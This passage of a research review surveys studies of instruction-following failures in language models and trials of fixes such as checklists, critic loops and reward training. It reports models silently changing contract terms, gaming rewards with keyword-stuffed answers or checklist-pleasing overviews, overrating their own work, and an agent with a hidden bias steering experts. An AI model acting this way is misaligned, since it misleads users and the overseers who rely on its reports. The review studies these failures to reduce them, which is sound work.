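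Models can also complete a task while openly objecting to it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 items that told them to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 complied while objecting on 17 items and refused on 8. GPT-5 complied while objecting on 5 and refused on 16. The other four models never objected while complying, and refused only once in total. These instructions were unusual and very different from one about a payment clause, but the 17 items show that an earlier Claude model could follow an instruction and state its disagreement in the same reply.

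General tests of whether models follow their developers' rules find lower failure rates than the audit did. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then put models under pressure in simulated conversations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Both newer models predate those in AlShikh's audit. The remaining failures mostly involved assigned personas, irreversible actions and invented figures, and routine drafting puts little of that kind of pressure on a model. A model can therefore have a low violation rate across hundreds of rules and still fail often on one of them.

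### Requests that called for a question

Sometimes a request is inadequate, and the faithful response is to ask for clarification. Gupta tested whether models do this in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, using 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, answered each prompt under two different standing instructions, for a total of 3,200 responses. A rule-based program sorted the responses into nine categories. The study counts a response as over-compliant if the model supplied substantive content when it should have asked for clarification, refused or deferred.

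The models did this 58.0% to 98.8% of the time. One of the two standing instructions told them to ask for clarification, but only GPT-4.1-mini over-complied less when given it.

The upper end of that range overstates the harm. For a request like the one about colleges in Rochester, an answer that states its assumption is arguably better than a clarifying question. Whether such an answer counts as over-compliance depends on the definition. Gupta later reported results under both a broad and a strict definition, and over-compliance remained pervasive. Answering a contradictory or nonsensical prompt is much harder to excuse, because the model has to drop or invent part of the request to do so.

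The later analysis also corrected a mistake in the original experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had repeatedly refused ambiguous prompts, a pattern no other model showed. The prompts had been sent one after another in the same conversation. The pattern disappeared when each prompt got its own session, so the experimental setup had caused it. Each refusal had probably made the next more likely, as happened with off-topic answers in the tests of single-subject assistants.

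Inadequate instructions can lead a model to change what the user specified without telling them. If a request contains two incompatible payment dates and the model picks one without comment, it has altered the specification, even though the choice reflects no preference between the dates.

### Failures that never reach a complaint

Every example in Pearl's article began with someone noticing a problem. Conversation logs have the same limitation on a larger scale. A researcher can search millions of chats for corrections such as "you missed" or "I asked for" and count them, which captures ordinary use in a way that no set of 145 prompts can. But a user writes such a message only after spotting the failure and deciding that it is worth a reply. The share of answers that draw a correction is roughly

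complaint rate = failure rate × share noticed × share of those reported

Ranking models by user complaints can favor the one that fails more often. Suppose a model leaves something out of 10% of its answers, users notice 40% of those omissions, and a quarter of those who notice write back. Users then complain about 1% of answers, a tenth of the true failure rate. If a second model fails 15% of the time but writes so smoothly that users notice only 20% of its failures, the same reporting rate produces complaints about only 0.75% of its answers.

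Counts of user corrections can overstate or understate how often a model fails. A correction that begins "I asked for" may introduce a requirement that the user had in mind but never typed, and some users are wrong about what they wrote. Other users abandon the conversation or fix the draft themselves, and leave no message to count. Complaints may also rise after a new release because users have started giving the model harder work.

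Silent changes are especially likely to escape notice because the draft still looks finished. A payment clause with the wrong number of days is harder to spot than an empty one. People also tend to go along with an assistant's choices. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which experts worked with an agent that had a hidden bias towards one option. They followed that bias 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Lasser notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people resist more when a decision matters to them.

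Researchers who want to measure how many failures go unnoticed would have to sample conversations at random, including those in which the user thanked the model, and check each answer against the request. This is slow, and for business documents it also requires access to contracts and policies that companies prefer to keep private. AlShikh's audit avoids both problems because it used orders set in advance and could compare every draft with its order. Its numbers can therefore include changes that a real manager would have signed without noticing.

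## Experiments on why it happens

A model's own account of why it changed a contract is weak evidence, and models can also be bad at predicting what they will do. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) asked 13 models to predict whether they would follow an instruction, then let them answer. Llama 3.3 70B predicted it would comply 14% of the time but complied 93% of the time.

To establish a cause, researchers have to change one thing, keep the rest fixed and see whether the failures change. They have tested some of the proposed explanations this way. Others rest on comparisons between models, which differ in so many ways that the comparisons can't show which difference is responsible.

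### Habits from training

Developers train models on thousands of example answers, most of them tidy, correct and well formatted. When a request goes against those conventions, the model may follow the conventions instead of the request.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on instructions that reverse conventions found in common training examples. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight types. One type asks, for example, for advice on several aspects of a problem without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Another asks for code without comments, and another for deliberately wrong answers. Judge models scored the answers and matched human experts 98% of the time. The table shows scores out of 100 on the English questions.

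| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 67.2 | 80.1 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (no thinking) | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

The last model in the table ranked fifth on IFEval, the older test of ordinary constraints, and at least eight places lower on this test. A model that follows ordinary constraints well can evidently still do badly on ones that go against convention.

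This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary the models' training. Some of the low scores may not be faults, since a model that won't give wrong answers on purpose may have learned the honesty its developers wanted. Habit also can't be equally strong everywhere, because every model in the table left out code comments about 80% of the time or more, even though commenting code is a very common convention.

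*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a cleaner way to test small models. Each model gets the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a clearly defined alternative. If it gives the usual answer both times, it has ignored the second instruction, and the difficulty of the input can't explain the failure.

Current models make a similar error when a question resembles a famous one. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, and ran each question six times. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the altered detail, or accepted a false premise.

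That comes to fewer than 1% of all the answers, and the researchers had kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. The 8% also depends on a judge model, which read one failed answer for each model and question. The figure describes the errors, but showing that the famous puzzle caused them would require comparing each altered puzzle with an equally hard one that has no famous original.

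### A pattern in the conversation

Researchers can also create a habit within a single conversation, which makes it much easier to test. In the simplest version of Camassa and Shiller's experiment, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 planted replies that all read "EU". The user asks a new question, and a program checks which word the model gives. Because the researchers chose the number of planted replies, a change in compliance as that number grows comes from the pattern or from the added length.

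Averaged over all the lengths and five pairs of fixed phrases, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B 1% of the time. Compliance fell to 50% or less after one planted reply for GPT-5.2 without reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and after 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

This result is good evidence for a suspicion raised by earlier experiments, that one rule-breaking reply serves as an example for the next. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain, because people rarely ask for the same word 50 times. When the task needed a longer and more varied answer, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French, average compliance rose from 27% to 43%. Follow-up tests on three models suggested that the variety of the replies mattered more than whether the question required reasoning.

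Copying the pattern is also not necessarily a mistake. A user who has received "EU" 50 times without complaining might be happy with it, but that is a weak justification after only one planted reply.

The study's most useful test of the habit explanation swapped the instructed answer with the planted one. In one condition, the instruction was to answer "I love being helpful" and the planted replies read "I hate being helpful". In another, the two sentences were reversed. On average, the models followed the instruction 32% of the time when it asked for the friendly sentence and 18% when it asked for the hostile one. The figures were 33% for "The earth is round" and 23% for "The earth is flat". Each pair uses the same two sentences in opposite roles, so the gap has to come from what the models had learned beforehand.

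Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the instructions that agreed with its trained values or with the facts, and 6% of those that didn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was one percentage point. So trained preferences cause some models to drop instructions but have little effect on others.

A competing signal can be much shorter than a run of planted replies. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) adds one sentence after an instruction that redefines a word, and reports that a model's interpretation of the instruction depends on how the two relate.

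### Two operations at once

A model that can do each half of a request may still fail to do both together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this with three small Qwen models, which learned six skills for editing the name or the total in a short record. Each skill was a *soft prompt*, a block of learned numbers that replaces a written instruction.

The researchers kept only pairs of edits where the model got each edit right at least 90% of the time on its own. If the two edits didn't affect each other, the model should have got both right at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). With both soft prompts in one call, it got both right 1.1% to 7.6% of the time, depending on the model. With one edit per call, and the second edit applied to the output of the first, it got both right 99% to 100% of the time.

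The second edit was usually the one missing. The first appeared in 60.3% to 71.5% of outputs, and the second in only 10.1% to 30.2%. The researchers had predicted the reverse.

The skills and records were the same in both arrangements, so running the edits together did cause the failures, but the reason is unknown. Using two calls gives the model extra computation and a written intermediate result, and either could explain the improvement. The researchers also altered the models' internal activity in several ways and found no shared mechanism. In a parallel set of tasks with strings of digits, most wrong outputs matched neither operation, so dropping the second step isn't a general rule even in these experiments.

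This result may not carry over to ordinary requests, since people don't type soft prompts. The same paper also reports a version with written procedures and worked examples in the prompt. In that version, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well in one call as in two when the edits concerned different fields. The average gap was 3.8 percentage points, compared with 97.8 for soft prompts. The model still did worse in one call on all six pairs of edits whose order changed the result.

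The councillor's questions about visits and Sunday opening are like edits to different fields, because neither answer depends on the other. A request to correct a budget and then summarise the corrected version is closer to the pairs that kept failing. These comparisons are extrapolations from small models editing tiny records.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This presumably helps them follow instructions, since they can go through the instructions first.

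In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran 14 models on IFEval with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Thirteen met fewer constraints with the prompt. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. On a second test with more complicated instructions, every model did worse with the prompt. Each model answered the same questions both times, so the prompt caused the drop in these models.

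The researchers read more than 1,500 cases to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with odd requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned its content carefully but overshot a word limit, or when it added something seemingly helpful, such as an English explanation in an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

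Their explanation is that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraint. To measure this, GPT-4o first marked the words in the prompt that stated each constraint. At each step *t* of writing the answer, every layer *l* of the model gives each earlier word *j* an attention weight *aⱼ*. The average weight on the set of marked words *C* is

α(*l*, *t*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ *aⱼ*(*l*, *t*), summed over the words *j* in *C*

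The researchers averaged attention to the constraint over the whole answer and subtracted the average with reasoning from the average without it. In most cases, attention was lower with reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model they show in most detail, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the answer worse.

This finding is only a correlation, because Li and colleagues measured attention without changing it. Some drop is also expected even if nothing goes wrong, because attention weights add up to 1 across everything the model has read and written, and several hundred words of reasoning take up some of that total. If that dilution caused the failures, longer reasoning should have done more harm, but they found no meaningful link with length.

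*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) compares successful and failed answers and suggests, in contrast, that too much attention to the constraints can interfere with solving the task. Both findings could be true if a model has to balance attention between the constraints and the task. For now, the attention explanation is a reasonable guess.

### Whether newer models still lose by reasoning

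Training a model to reason differs from prompting an older model to reason step by step. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested models whose built-in reasoning can be turned on or off, keeping the weights and prompt the same. With reasoning on, five Qwen3 models met every constraint on a smaller share of IFEval prompts, with drops of 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. Of four Tencent Hunyuan models, three improved and one didn't change.

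The averages are small, but with thinking, 10% to 20% of prompts in the Qwen3 models switched between passing and failing, in both directions. Scores rose by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as counting or coordinating its parts. They fell by 8.5 points on constraints on exact form, where a stray comma causes a failure.

The second figure is partly circular. Senthil Kumar put constraints into the exact-form group because they had got worse in Qwen3. The Hunyuan models are a fairer check because the groups were already fixed. In those models, planning constraints gained 10.6 to 20.1 points and exact-form constraints lost 5.3 to 9.6, so the split seems real.

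Much of the loss on exact form may come from length, because a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. When the two answers in a pair were similar in length, the loss was about 2 points rather than 8.5. This comparison leaves out the pairs in which thinking changed the length most, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the loss is due to length.

Simple forgetting doesn't fit very well either. Senthil Kumar scored how relevant each model's reasoning was to the constraint, and for planning constraints the score barely correlated with success (about 0.02). Models could evidently discuss a rule and then break it. Camassa and Shiller saw the same thing in Hermes-4 70B, which sometimes reasoned to the right word and then wrote the wrong one. Kelly and colleagues found this failure between working out what to write and writing it in 42 of 132 slips on simple text procedures, mostly by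 small models.

For the leading models, reasoning now mostly helps. It raised GPT-5.2's compliance from 57% to 92% in the more varied of the planted-reply experiments. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks, including strict formatting, fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Their score requires all 16 answers across four versions of a question to be correct, so it magnifies small differences. On the whole benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18 points at low effort, but GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5.

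The 2025 result no longer holds as a general warning against reasoning, but reasoning still hurts some open models when a task depends on exact characters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 81.9% with thinking and 89.9% without, while thinking made no real difference to Gemma 4 31B.

### What training rewards

If raters overlook a broken requirement, training on their preferences does little to discourage it.

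Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured what raters overlook in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024). One group of crowdworkers gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, while another marked specific errors in the same answers. A refusal lowered the overall score by nearly a full point. Misrepresenting or changing information from the request, which is close to a silent change, lowered it by about a fifth of a point.

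The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the same models sound more or less confident, and carefully checked a sample of the answers. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors and more changes to the user's information when the answer sounded confident. Because the experiment varied the tone deliberately, this is fair evidence that a confident tone hides such errors. Tone didn't significantly affect how often crowdworkers noticed irrelevant content or broken formatting rules.

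Confident answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may come across as more confident. There is less evidence on length. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. None of these results directly measures omissions, because the list of errors had no category for a skipped question.

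The evidence that raters' tastes affect models' behaviour is weaker still. Llama 2, which Meta trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

Preference training can also make models better at following instructions. Camassa and Shiller tested the open model OLMo 3.1 32B after each of three training stages, which used example answers, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rewards for results that a program can check. The preference stage improved the model's resistance to planted replies the most, but the finished model still followed the instruction only 11% of the time with fixed phrases and 22% with longer answers.

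Rewarding models only for checkable results may also cause these failures. If a maths answer gets a reward of 1 for the right number and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer that ignores the user's 100-word limit gets the same reward as one that respects it, so training does nothing to teach the limit. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* reports failures that fit this explanation. The researchers read 50 of them, and one of the two main types was an answer that solved the core problem but missed a requirement about its output or completeness.

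The over-trained model that filled a maths answer with keywords failed in the opposite way. Its training rewarded meeting the constraints, and it neglected the question. This makes it plausible that models neglect whatever the reward leaves out. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, reward only one for also meeting the user's other requirements, and compare how often each meets them.

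### What requests leave unsaid

Some failures begin with the user. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues cite a study in which people tried to convey a complete set of instructions through a chat and succeeded only 34% of the time.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tests the same requirements with and without a sentence that states them. Leaving a requirement out caused accuracy to fall by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%.

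Surprisingly, the models often guessed requirements that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. But rewording the rest of the prompt could change these guesses completely, and a model update was almost twice as likely to worsen performance on an unstated requirement as on a stated one. A company's assistant that has always added the right disclaimer may stop doing so after an update if its prompt never asked for one.

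The scope-statement experiment with coding agents supports the same explanation. But missing information can't explain why a model fails to meet a requirement stated in the request.

### Which causes fit which failures

Constraint violations have the best-supported explanations. Conflicting patterns in the conversation cause them, as do trained preferences in some models. Reasoning causes some violations of exact form, at least in smaller open models. Adding constraints also makes each one harder to meet, as the program-scored tests showed. Attention may be part of the mechanism behind any of these effects, but nobody has shown this yet.

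Scope drift probably has several causes. Missing limits explain most of the unwanted changes by coding agents. Judging by the cases that Li and colleagues read, reasoning can lead models to add unrequested explanations. Models seem to give redirected answers because they answer a more familiar version of the question. This may be why the library answer described the summer drop when the councillor had asked for its cause, since reports describe trends far more often than they explain them. This explanation of the library answer is conjecture.

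Partial answers are the hardest of these failures to explain. Unstated requirements account only for those that omit something the user never asked for explicitly. The soft-prompt experiment produced clear omissions, but most of them disappeared on unrelated edits once the larger model had written procedures. Raters who don't notice gaps would do little to discourage them, but that too is conjecture until someone measures it in training. None of these experiments explains why a capable model skips one of three plain questions when the source contains the answer.

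Silent changes to business documents might come from trained preferences. On the fixed-phrase tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap between instructions that agreed with its values and those that didn't, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude models also made the most silent changes in AlShikh's audit. But a phrase like "I hate being helpful" is very different from a payment term, and the audit tested later models. Researchers could use a swap here too, giving a model two orders that are identical except that one specifies payment in 30 days and the other in 90. If the model lowered the 90 but never changed the 30, a preference for prompt payment would explain the change much better than carelessness.

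## Trials of ways to reduce the failures

A remedy can work even if nobody knows exactly why the failure happens. Users can reword the request, developers can add checks around the model, and AI companies can change what training rewards.

### Changing the request

Numbering the parts of a request is common advice, but its benefit is unproven. The bulleted lists in Laban and Hayashi's experiment brought no visible improvement over the original instructions, although the rewording itself may have lowered performance. Numbering does help the user notice when an answer skips a part.

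A more thorough rewrite of the prompt may help more. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compares raw prompts, prompts improved with a checklist, and prompts that had the model ask clarifying questions first, in a small trial. The outputs averaged 5.67 out of 8 for raw prompts, 7.50 for checklist prompts and 6.67 with clarifying questions, which also took almost twice as many turns. In several trials, Grok asked relevant questions but then strayed from the task. The scores measure overall quality, so they don't show how many omissions the checklist prevented.

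A larger trial tested setting a constraint apart from the rest of the request. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal put the formatting rule first, under the words "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow it. Three models followed the rule 90% to 100% of the time, compared with 67% to 88% when it was part of an ordinary request. The comparison is biased toward the new layout because the ordinary requests also included a second task, which the new version dropped.

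o4-mini's accuracy on single arithmetic problems fell from 93.3% with no formatting rule to 85.9% with the highlighted one. The paper's headline drop, from 93% to 27%, is between one problem without a rule and three problems with a rule. Mittal doesn't report accuracy for an unhighlighted rule, so the loss could come from the rule itself rather than the highlighting.

Telling coding agents what is out of bounds worked very well when the scope statement named exactly what they could change, but a general request for restraint is weaker. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) told Olmo3 7B, a small open model, to change only what an edit required and to leave names, control flow and error handling alone where possible. Its edits became slightly smaller on code written by three of five models and larger on code written by the other two.

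When a model is asked to name what it left out, it mostly adds a warning, and much of the content is still missing. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 everyday decisions. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to mention carbon monoxide. The models' stored notes described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user asked for a simple answer. Cahyono then instructed the models never to drop information that could change the decision or affect the user's safety, money or legal position, and to state in one line if details were missing.

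With the instruction, only 2% to 8% of answers had an undisclosed gap. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that share fell from 54% to 5%, but the share of answers missing something critical fell only from 68% to 58%. For GPT-6 Luna, the share missing something critical stayed at 26%. Disclosure is still useful because a user who knows about a gap can ask about it.

Answering in two stages restored more of the content in four of the five models. The model first listed one to three things the user had to know, based on the question and the relevant facts but not on the user's preferences, and then applied the preferences. This also helped with choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. The share of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers that picked an option without explaining the trade-off fell from 60% to 15%.

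### A loop of checking and repairing

Listing what matters before writing is also the first step of a *check-and-repair loop*, which a developer can put around any model. For the councillor's request, the loop would work as follows.

1. A model lists the requirements from the request alone, before it has seen a draft. Here it should find six.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. A checker takes the requirements one at a time and points to the passage that meets each one. It can't find a passage that gives the cause of the summer drop, so that requirement fails.
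4. The model repairs the failures and leaves everything else alone. It adds the roof repairs and the cost of Sunday opening, and deletes the recommendation.
5. The checker goes through the whole list again, because the additions may have pushed the answer past 120 words. The loop ends when everything passes or the budget runs out, in which case the answer should tell the user what is still missing.

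If a model meets each of ten requirements with probability 0.95, independently, about 60% of its answers are complete. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the misses and the model repairs all of those. The probability of meeting each requirement rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99, so in theory about 90% of answers are complete (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

Real checkers also raise false alarms, and real repairs fail. Let *c* be the share of misses the checker catches and *r* the share of those that the model repairs. Let *f* be the share of met requirements that the checker wrongly flags and *b* the share of those that the needless repair breaks. After one round, the chance of meeting a requirement is

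*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

The table applies this to ten requirements with *p* = 0.95. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Checker and repair | Each requirement met | All ten met |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0.950 | 60% |
| Catches 80% of misses, all repairs work | 0.990 | 90% |
| As above, but flags 5% of met requirements and breaks a fifth of those | 0.981 | 82% |
| As above, but flags 10% of met requirements and breaks half of those | 0.943 | 55% |
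| Catches 80% of misses, a tenth of repairs work | 0.954 | 62% |
| Never catches half the misses, catches 80% of the rest, all repairs work | 0.970 | 74% |

In the fourth row, the loop does more harm than good, as it does whenever it spoils more than about 4% of the requirements the draft had already met. Even a 5% false-alarm rate makes more than half of all flags wrong, because the draft had already met most of the requirements.

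The last row shows what happens when the checker overlooks the same things as the writer. A second round would bring the share of complete answers to 98% if every miss had the same 80% chance of being caught. If the checker can never detect half of the misses, the share cannot rise above 78%, however many rounds are run.

An 80% catch rate is also optimistic for some tasks. The best method that Fox and colleagues tried on medical notes caught 37% of omissions. At that rate, about 73% of answers would be complete, even if the checker raised no false alarms. A checker should do better on requirements that the user has written down.

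### Finding the miss is the hard part

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled test of such loops, gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems, including bar exam questions, university essays and mathematics. The models could revise each answer, producing up to five versions, and GPT-4.1 marked each version against the problem's checklist of about ten items. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro met every item.

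| Help with revising | First answer | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| A list of the items it had failed | 29.5% | 94.7% |

Without help, almost no model improved much. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly, from 8.1% to 7.9%. In DeepSeek-R1's first revision, 2.6% of results went from correct to incorrect and only 1.4% from incorrect to correct. Most models could fix a fault when told about it, although Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1% even when told exactly what it had missed. When Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half of the checklist, the models fixed those items but still did poorly on the rest.

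The 75.8% is higher than a user could expect from listing the requirements of an ordinary request. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the solution. A checklist drawn from the councillor's message would ask for the cause of the summer drop without mentioning a roof. Still, the gap between 31.3% and 75.8% is a strong reason to give the model a list instead of simply asking it to check its work. (OpenAI's GDPval prompt included a similar step, but nobody tested it on its own.)

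### Whether a second model helps

A separate checker might catch what the writer missed. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested several arrangements on 105 programming problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role.

| Arrangement | Model roles | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% |
| The writer reviews its own work | 1 | 77% |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% |
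| Three reviewers and one who combines their reports | 5 | 82% |
| A reviewer and a critic of the review | 3 | 87% |

In the last arrangement, the reviewer and critic debated the review, and the writer edited the code only once they agreed. All the roles used the same model, so the gain must come from how they interacted. The gain was about ten problems, and it would probably be a little smaller on new problems because Qiu and Gill developed the method step by step on this same test.

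When the researchers moved the method to reviewing 100 real code changes, its F1 score was 0.457, while the simpler methods scored about 0.50. In one case, the critic raised a genuine bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic accepted the dismissal. In another, the critic accepted all of the reviewer's vague concerns and added one of its own. The researchers then required disagreements to be settled with evidence from the code, and the score rose to 0.533, the best of the group. This rule should also suit ordinary requests, since a checker that has to quote the sentence giving the Sunday cost can't agree that the answer covers it if that sentence is missing.

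The first test measured whether code was right, and the second measured how closely the review comments matched those of human reviewers. Neither measured whether an answer did everything the user asked. *Verification Mirage* (2026) did not measure this either, but it shows how badly shared blind spots can affect a loop. Six models answered questions about medical images, then checked and revised their answers over five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. The checker accepted 87.67% of the initially wrong answers at some point in the process. A better checking method reduced this to 42.72%, but repeated correction still brought no large gain.

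Some faults also remain because the model can't do the task. *ReFlect* (2026) reports that repair on hard reasoning problems produced a correct answer in only 5% to 16% of cases, whatever form the feedback took. A missing Sunday figure is much easier to repair if the source contains it.

When requirements conflict, fixing one violation can cause another. For example, a model may cut a required point to meet a length limit, then restore the point and exceed the limit again. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a loop that addresses violations one by one with a method that maps the conflicts before drafting. Mapping the conflicts first resolved up to 19.7 percentage points more of the directly opposed constraints and took nearly 70% fewer turns.

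### The worker-critic loop in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety used a check-and-repair loop on the freelance projects in its 2026 update of the Remote Labor Index. The AI workers tended to overrate their own work, so the team added an independent critic agent. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's brief. The worker then revised until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out, which was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens (pieces of text that models are billed for) cost more.

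The team says the loop improved results and helped turn extra spending into better work. But the team gives no automation rate without the loop, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement over older systems came from the loop.

The result for Fable 5 also shows that a critic's approval may mean little. Human evaluators rejected 84.2% of its projects. The team had set the budgets so that few projects would hit the cap, which suggests that the critic approved many deliverables that a client would have refused. A larger budget doesn't help when the critic can't operate 3D software properly, because it will miss the same crude 3D model that the worker missed.

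### Rewarding constraints that a program can check

A loop takes extra computation on every request, while training takes a lot once and then improves first drafts. Models are often able to follow an instruction that they usually break. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two small models did over 20% better on IFEval when they could try 64 times instead of once. Training can make the compliant answers more likely on the first try.

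Pyatkin and colleagues, who made IFBench, did this with a method known as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). They attached up to six constraints to each of tens of thousands of ordinary instructions. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a program rewarded each answer for the constraints it met. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

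Training then makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. No human has to rank anything.

Training included the 25 constraints from IFEval and 29 new ones, but none from IFBench, so IFBench measures whether the skill carries over to constraints the model wasn't trained on. The table shows the results for a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to another model's on general requests.

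| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded only for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Also rewarded for general quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The skill carried over to constraints the model had not been trained on, with a gain of 19 points. Training on several constraints at once helped, as did training on a wider variety.

But general quality dropped by more than a third. When GPT-4.1 judged how well the answers did the underlying task, ignoring the constraints, it ranked those from before the training higher. The trained models tend to obey a constraint at the expense of the task, for example when asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. The potted-flowers answer that consisted of repeated keywords is the extreme case.

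To correct this, the researchers added a second model that scored the overall quality of each answer. An answer that met the constraints gained an extra point if this score was high and lost half a point if it was low. This restored most of the general quality, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to 4.5. Some of the difference may come from shorter training, but developers who use this method still seem to face a trade-off between obeying unusual rules and writing good answers.

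### Rewarding a checklist

Checklists can cover requirements that no program can test. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes training on 130,000 real instructions, each with its own checklist. To write the checklists, the researchers had small models answer each instruction, then used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to list the ways such answers could fail. These checklists worked better than ones made by turning the instruction directly into questions.

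The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each instruction. The larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, with help from a program where possible, and weighted the items by importance. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used them to train the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

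On FollowBench, a test the model hadn't trained on, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. On InFoBench, another outside test, the share of individual requirements met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. The gain was largest for constraints on content, such as a request to also consider inflation when discussing interest rates. Missing a constraint like this is close to giving a partial answer. On IFEval, the strict score for whole prompts barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.6%.

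The checklist seems to matter. When the same large model judged answers without one, training made the smaller model slightly worse on all three tests. Checklists also beat two ready-made *reward models* (models trained to score answers as people would) on IFEval and FollowBench. One of these did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, however, so the paper's title is too broad. Unlike the program-only reward, checklists didn't lower general quality, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 33.5 to 36.2.

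In early versions of the training, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, presumably because an overview can touch on every item on the list of requirements. The researchers then added one requirement to every list, that the answer address the request directly and without off-topic material. Grading took about four days on eight high-end processors, compared with three hours for the training itself.

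### Rewarding expert rubrics

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduced a test of 1,645 prompts with checklists written by human experts. The checklists average six to ten criteria, depending on the type of prompt. The prompts cover complicated single requests, long conversations and standing instructions from a developer. Experts couldn't write checklists for the whole training set, so the team used the experts' work to train one model to write checklists and another to mark answers against them. Training raised the marking model's agreement with humans, measured by F1, from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

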